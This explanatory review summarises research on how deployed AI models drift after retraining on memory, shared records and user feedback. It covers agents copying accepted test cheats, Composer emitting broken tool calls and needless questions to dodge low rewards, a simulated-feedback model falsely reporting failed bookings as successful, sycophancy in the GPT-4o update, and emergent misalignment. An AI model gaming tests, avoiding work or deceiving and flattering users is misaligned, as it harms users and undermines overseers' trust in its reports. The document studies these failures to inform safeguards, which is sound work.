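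Shao and colleagues also let a customer service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated interactions, and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable at first, then became much less safe at interaction 60. Shortly before this, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. This was a single simulation, but it illustrates how monitoring can miss a sudden change. A company that checked the agent after 50 interactions would have found nothing wrong and seen no gradual decline. Checking the agent after any unusually generous decision might have caught the change sooner.

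Tools that an agent builds for one setting can cause problems when it reuses them in another. In one example, an agent wrote a program to remove names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later used the program on medical records, but the program left in ages and postcodes, which could help someone identify the patients. This is the portability trap that Selbst and colleagues described, except that here the agent is both the developer and the deployer. Across 25 pairs of tasks, eight models behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

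Agents can also adopt tools that other people have written. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When the researchers explicitly told it to check for safety, it refused 69% of the time, so it could recognise many of the dangers but had not been checking for them.

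In one study, researchers used software to search for a better workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows) for ordinary programming tasks. After 20 rounds, the search had produced a workflow that wrote three solutions and combined them into one answer. Nothing about this workflow looked unsafe, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. For these requests, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which was often the most dangerous.

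Some agents train their own models on tasks they make up. Shao and colleagues found that all the models they tested became less safe after this training, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful.

The simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the programming agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. An instruction to consider safety when combining answers raised refusals under the new workflow from 5.6% to 13.1%. Deleting the memory or restoring the old workflow would presumably work better, but the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned.

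### Newer models and a trial on a live website

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of memory shortcuts on 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of the 11 acted unsafely in at least 90% of cases when they had the misleading records. Nine of those ten made no unsafe choices there without the records. The results in finance were milder, and GPT-5.2 made no unsafe choices there even with the records. Several of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is better evidence that the weakness persisted in newer models than that the method is sound.

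Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choices in any field. The experiment does not explain why, but it shows that an agent can read a record of rewarded shortcuts without copying them. A safety reminder in the prompt had uneven effects on the other models. It cut GPT-5.2's unsafe choices in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service. Two models did slightly worse in sales with the reminder, though with about ten cases per field, that difference could easily be due to chance.

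Liu and colleagues also tested agents outside the laboratory by connecting them for 48 hours to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. The agents could edit their own memories and the file containing their core instructions. The researchers then gave four models the instructions that one agent had rewritten, and tried to trick the models with 30 web pages containing hidden commands. The attacks succeeded no more often than before. For the weakest model, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

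The agents probably changed this way because of what they had been reading. Of the 100 most popular posts on the site, 34 were about security awareness. Agents that spent two days among posts about fraud or flattery might have changed differently. The trial was also short, and the researchers tested resistance to only one kind of attack. Still, it is useful evidence that accumulated experience can make an agent safer as well as less safe.

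### Cheating that spreads between agents

When several agents share a record of their work, one agent's behaviour becomes part of another's input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 laboratory experiments with 20,111 agents whose model weights stayed fixed. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem.

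Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading in one extra sentence that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, compared with four of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

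Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. They can also learn a working method from another agent's cheat, which would explain why many copied cheats even when the label said "rejected". In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. A company that measured only how well its reviewer caught cheating would have recorded a success rate of over 99%.

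The habit mostly faded when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. By contrast, the notes of Shao's programming agent were enough to weaken its refusals. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove a bad influence or preserve it, depending on what the agent wrote down.

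Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. But on the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Models responded very differently to seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. These figures come from programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. They do not measure how often cheating starts or spreads among agents that companies have deployed.

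Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents still cheated. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Deployers could also easily try deleting rejected cheats from the shared record, but the experiments did not test whether this would stop other agents from copying them.

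## What happens when a model is trained on its own users' reactions?

When a developer retrains a model on users' reactions, the product changes for everyone, including people who have never rated an answer, whereas notes in an agent's memory affect only the systems that read them.

Developers have good reasons to want data on users' reactions. They have traditionally paid people to compare answers using written guidelines, but those people may not want the same things as the public. A thumbs-up from a user is free and comes from someone with a real question. However, it records only that the user liked the answer at that moment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between the result a developer wants and the score it can measure, and treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking.

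### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not give the weights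 of the signals or test the same update without the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release gave conflicting results. The model generally did well on sets of test questions, but none of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

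The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result could therefore reflect the success of that training even if the answers weren't good for users.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The update had good numbers, but a few experienced people had doubts about it. OpenAI released it anyway, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

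The release finished on Friday 25 April. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly because it needed no retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the effects to be subtle. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is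 a sensible aim but much harder to measure than a click.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their analysis assumes that training finds the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model. The new probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

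$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the original probability, $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training favours high rewards more strongly when $\tau$ is smaller.

Suppose a user states something false, and every answer either agrees or corrects the mistake. Let $p$ be the original share of answers that agree, and suppose each of these earns $\Delta$ more reward than each correction. The new share $p'$ follows from

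$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\tau}$$

In an invented example, 30% of a model's answers agree with the user before training, agreeing earns 0.4 more reward, and $\tau$ is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.4/0.2} = e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises them from 0.43 to 3.17. After training, about 76% of answers agree with the user.

A reward gap of 0.4 does not require a strong preference. Developers often learn rewards from pairs of answers with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers the agreeing answer is

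$$P(\text{prefers agreement}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a gap of 0.4, people choose the agreeing answer about 60% of the time, and training on those choices can produce a model that agrees about 75% of the time. The effect is smaller for a model that reliably corrects a particular mistake. If only 1% of its original answers agreed, the same training would raise the share to about 7%.

Weak training shifts a model toward the kind of answer with the higher average reward. Stronger training can favor a kind with a lower average if a few of its answers earn very high rewards. Suppose all corrections earn 0.3, while one in ten agreeing answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Agreement earns only 0.1 on average, so weak training ($\tau = 1$) reduces it from 30% to 27% of answers. But stronger training ($\tau = 0.2$) raises it to 60%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the rare,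 highly rewarded answers. A developer who first tested the reward with weak training could be reassured by the drop in agreement, then see agreement rise at full strength.

The same reasoning suggests how several changes could each pass a test and still fail together, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. Suppose the original reward is 0.3 higher for correction than for agreement, and each of three changes reduces that difference by 0.12. With any one change, the reward for correction is still 0.18 higher, so training reduces agreement. With all three, the reward for agreement is 0.06 higher, so training increases it. The effects of real changes may not simply add up, but testing each change separately cannot rule out a combined failure.

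Shapira and colleagues also measured reward gaps in practice. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Feedback can therefore teach a model to correct users as well as to flatter them.

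One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 0.4 would keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size prevents agreement from increasing with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they did not test the penalty. A developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express indirectly, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

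### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

The size of the problem depends on what people reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human judgements to see whether people preferred the more agreeable of two answers. In data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The difference was 10.6 points among paid crowdworkers and only 1.5 points among annotators in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless because it concerned true claims.

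The datasets differed much more when users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships. Chatbot Arena users favoured agreeable answers by 23.4 points and the crowdworkers by 3.4 points, while the international annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a question also rates the answer, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. The Chatbot Arena result fits this suspicion, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. If it is right, thumbs-up buttons are an especially risky source of rewards, because the user who clicks nearly always wrote the question.

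Preference training also explains less of the sycophancy in finished models than many researchers have assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In one model, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came from a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

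These models were small, with up to eight billion weights, and none learned from its own users' live reactions. Their earlier training data also included many answers written by larger models that had been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced them indirectly. Yang and colleagues give good reason to doubt that removing user ratings would eliminate sycophancy, but their results are compatible with OpenAI's account that a new reward made an existing tendency worse.

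### Giving users' reactions more weight

OpenAI changed several things at once, but Meta ran a live experiment that mainly varied the weight on user feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. They chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted Love reactions, and randomly assigned users to them.

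| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model said goodbye more often because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, since an early goodbye attracts hearts without helping anyone.

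Some other changes would be harder to notice. Replies became more cheerful, and both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline reply ended by asking what was on their mind. The reply with a higher predicted chance of a Love reaction instead offered reassurance and a list of resources. Some people may prefer that, but if a chatbot doesn't ask, a user in danger may never mention it.

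Love reactions were also rare. Users gave them to about one message in 1,000, so the 28% increase brought the rate to roughly 1.3 in 1,000. Reactions to a tiny share of messages thus changed the replies that everyone received. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom reward a refusal. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but the safety score still fell somewhat in both versions. They also warn that longer-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from individual replies. That makes OpenAI's promise to favour long-term satisfaction hard to keep.

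Another Meta team used reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. Because user signals were noisy, it based its main reward on trained annotators' judgments. It also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used those predictions only to help select training examples.

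Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in live tests. The exception was version 12. The number of people using it hardly changed, and use among active users fell by 2.9%. Before the live test, the team's reward model had scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They now treat a preference rate above 65%, or a large difference between the two sets of prompts, as a warning.

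The new limit helps protect engagement, which the team was trying to raise. It would not detect a version that raised engagement by making people dependent on a character. The team has separate safety checks, but a developer would need to measure dependence directly to know whether users were becoming dependent.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its models on users' reactions far more often. It started with Tab, a model that suggests the next change as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

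$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before but were interrupted less often.

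In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe a similar process for Composer, a model that edits code and uses tools such as a command line. They report that Cursor begins each cycle by collecting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours.

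In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The gains were modest, but whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence of its value than whether the user liked it at first.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. The first involved tool calls, the formatted requests it writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Under the Tab formula, for example, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success earns −0.15 on average, while avoiding it earns 0. Tab is supposed to avoid bad suggestions, but when Composer avoids a task, the user doesn't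 get the work they asked for. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other exploit was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so asking a question avoided any penalty for bad code. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward to stop the decline.

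A short cycle lets a developer fix such problems quickly, and Jackson and colleagues add that fresh data reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. But a problem that takes days to recognise can persist through many rounds of training. OpenAI began fully rolling back its GPT-4o update about four days after it started releasing it. A five-hour cycle could produce up to 19 checkpoints in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before.

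### Can users expose a model that cheats?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live reactions gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object if the model doesn't help. Each attempted cheat therefore helps show developers what to fix.

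The argument works well when users can see the failure. A programmer whose code does not run will probably complain, undo the edit or ask again. But Composer's exploits show that a complaint helps only if it affects the reward. People who received broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it did not.

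Users may also miss a failure in code that appears to work. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, but a security flaw might stay unnoticed for months. Until someone finds the flaw, the edit counts as one that users kept.

The argument is weaker still for personal advice, where people may like an answer that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used a language model to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

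Ratings were also above average when the conversation showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgements in ways that went against their own values, often with signs of regret. Some people, for example, sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had drafted, then wished they had trusted their own instincts. Users therefore mainly penalised harms they recognised, since someone who believes in an imaginary conspiracy has no reason to give a thumbs-down to the chatbot that confirmed it.

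This evidence is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) points in the same direction. People considered hypothetical conflicts and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply from an AI. Those who read the sycophantic reply rated its quality 0.6 points higher and were more inclined to use the AI again. They were also more convinced that they were in the right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 1.3 points lower, compared with a typical score of about 5 without sycophancy. Training on these ratings would therefore favour the sycophantic reply.

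A developer does not have to copy this bias into its rewards. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither substantially increased nor reduced the share that encouraged users to give up their own judgement. The raw ratings would suggest an increase.

The GPT-4o case partly supports Cursor's argument, because feedback after the full release helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days. But staff had to interpret that feedback alongside other evidence. The ratings from the earlier A/B test had been positive, and training on them automatically would have pushed the model further in the same direction.

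### When only a few users are susceptible

Even harm that most people would recognise can go unnoticed if most never encounter it. Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

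When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds. One group of users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model began to encourage them. Others asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. These users could not see the error themselves and reacted badly when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

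The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving the others appropriate advice. It relied on clues in the conversation, such as signs that a person was easily persuaded or dependent on the chatbot, and did not have to be told outright that these users were gullible.

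This pattern is easy to miss in an average. If a model gave harmful answers in 90% of its conversations with 2% of its users, only 1.8% of all conversations would be harmful. A standard test that lacked the relevant clues might show no harm. The model trained with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training.

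The obvious remedies were unreliable. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the published tests. The researchers also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings, which was to discourage users from booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

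No real users took part, and the model is tiny and old by current standards. Later evidence supports some of what Williams and colleagues assumed. Meta's experiment showed that training on real reactions can produce reward hacking in a deployed chatbot. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The ratings of Claude suggest that some real users do reward answers that could harm them. But Han and colleagues did not report whether susceptible people received different answers, and OpenAI described the GPT-4o problem as a change in the model's default personality. So the evidence that a model can learn to single out susceptible users still comes only from simulations.

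Developers can check for this possibility. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversations it was trained on, because those conversations contain clues that a general test lacks. Outside testers usually don't have the conversations, so they can't do this. A developer could also compare the model's answers to the same question from users with different histories, much as Kempermann and colleagues did with different profiles, and repeat the comparison after each round of training.

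## Why does retraining change behaviour that nobody meant to change?

A language model uses the same weights for every answer, whether it is correcting a program or discussing a headache. When a developer retrains the model to change one kind of answer, the training algorithm adjusts weights that other kinds also depend on, so those answers can change in ways that are hard to foresee. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one such side effect, which was mostly funny.

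### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The first clear sign came in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" asked colleagues to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

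The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in answers using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. Nerdy answers were only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

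OpenAI used a reward signal to train its models in the nerdy style, and unintentionally rewarded them for mentioning creatures such as goblins. When staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, the signal favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not by itself explain the goblins in other answers. But when OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer over the course of training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in each. The company describes a loop with five steps:

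1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers happen to contain a creature.
3. The model mentions creatures more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and mentions creatures more readily still.

From the fourth step on, the model is imitating examples, so the habit can spread without any Nerdy reward. GPT-5.5 picked up the habit this way. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Repeated training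 on generated text can also degrade a model more generally.

In its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt. The instruction, which appeared twice, told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. An instruction like this can suppress the words, but it does not change the model's weights.

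OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. Its explanation therefore rests on correlations, though they fit together well.

### How training in one setting affects another

Suppose one step of training changes the weights $\theta$ slightly to increase the reward $J$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and the gradient $\nabla J$ lists how much the reward would change with each weight. Now let $B$ be some other behaviour, such as how often the model mentions goblins in answers about tax. To a first approximation, it changes by

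$$B(\theta') - B(\theta) \approx \eta\,\nabla B(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta)$$

The behaviour stays the same only if this product is zero, meaning the effects of all the shared weights cancel out. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

In a toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, the natural logarithm of the odds of mentioning a goblin is $a$ normally and $a+b$ with the Nerdy prompt. Training with the prompt raises both weights equally, because each contributes equally to the sum. If each rises by 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4 with the prompt and 2.7 without it, even though every training example included the prompt. OpenAI saw nearly equal increases with and without the prompt, as if almost all of the change had gone into $a$.

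Goblins were fairly easy to trace because anyone can search for a word. Suppose instead that a reward for a cheerful personality gives slightly higher scores to answers without warnings. A pharmacy assistant who never chose that personality might then ask about a child's dose and get an answer that leaves out a warning. This habit would be harder to trace because there would be no single word to search for, and one missing warning would look like an ordinary mistake.

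In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in two small open models and found that harmful habits can spread in the same way. They fine-tuned the models to show one of four habits, including reward hacking and sycophancy, under one of 15 system prompts, then measured the habit under other prompts. A habit tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. Training with the plain prompt "You are a helpful assistant" was therefore risky.

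The researchers also tried a remedy, which was to penalise the model for changing its default behaviour while it learned the new task:

$$\text{total penalty} = \text{task error} + \text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training assign to each answer under the default prompt. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much they differ, and the average is over many requests. The table shows how often each habit appeared after training with the "helpful assistant" prompt.

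| Model and habit | Training prompt | Other prompts | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

Reward hacking spread even more completely than the goblins. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a grader that the model could trick. The model had never cheated before this training, but afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. A similar penalty cut both rates to 0.2% or less and preserved most of the model's improvement at programming.

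On this theory, a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should have mostly confined the goblin habit to answers given under that prompt. Earlier training may explain why the habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model the habit with no system prompt, then again under a more specific one, the gap between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. OpenAI's reuse of answers containing goblins could have had a similar effect.

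It is unclear how well the penalty would work in a large commercial model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the usual training settings and forms of regularisation (penalties that limit how much a model changes) generally could not reduce the spread of a trait without also reducing the learning the developer wanted. Both results may be right, because that study looked at spread between subject areas and Zhao and colleagues looked at spread between system prompts.

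### When customers fine-tune a model

Many companies fine-tune a supplier's model on their own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could weaken safety training even when the examples were harmless. The researchers fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and helpful answers. After one pass through the collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5%, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat did so for 16.1%, up from 0.3%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another public collection, also raised the rate for both models.

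*SafeTune* (2026) describes a likely mechanism. Safety training seems to depend on a small part of the space of possible weight changes, and training for an ordinary task overwrites it. Protecting that part may be difficult, because *SafeTune* also cites evidence that the changes for safety and for ability do not separate cleanly. Shao and colleagues saw a similar loss of safety in agents that made up their own tasks and trained themselves on them.

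Both of Qi's models are now very old. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), is the best recent check on realistic customer fine-tuning, and its results are more reassuring. They fine-tuned four small models for tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and reading comprehension, and tested each with 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. By the last pass, when the models usually did their task best, the two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as they had been before fine-tuning. The model with one billion weights became less safe, and the one with four billion, which started out fairly unsafe, became safer.

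Qi and colleagues mostly stopped training after one pass, which may have been close to the worst moment. But the newer study also shows that these measurements are unreliable. Models that had learned to answer with a single letter often answered unsafe requests that way too, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as harmful. The conclusions also changed with the choice of benchmark and judge. Moreover, an average over four models doesn't show how retraining will affect a particular product. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning had made three families of models less safe and one safer.

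### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws, which the user had not requested and was not warned about. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. A model they trained on secure code did not give such answers.

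Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though 6% would still be a lot for a chatbot with many users.

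When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of 12 open models did in both of their training runs. Both had more than 200 billion weights, so a large model could become misaligned even if a small one didn't in the same test. The misalignment also appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it became significant, the models had on average picked up 93% of the insecure coding habit. A developer could therefore often have avoided the misalignment by saving checkpoints and stopping early.

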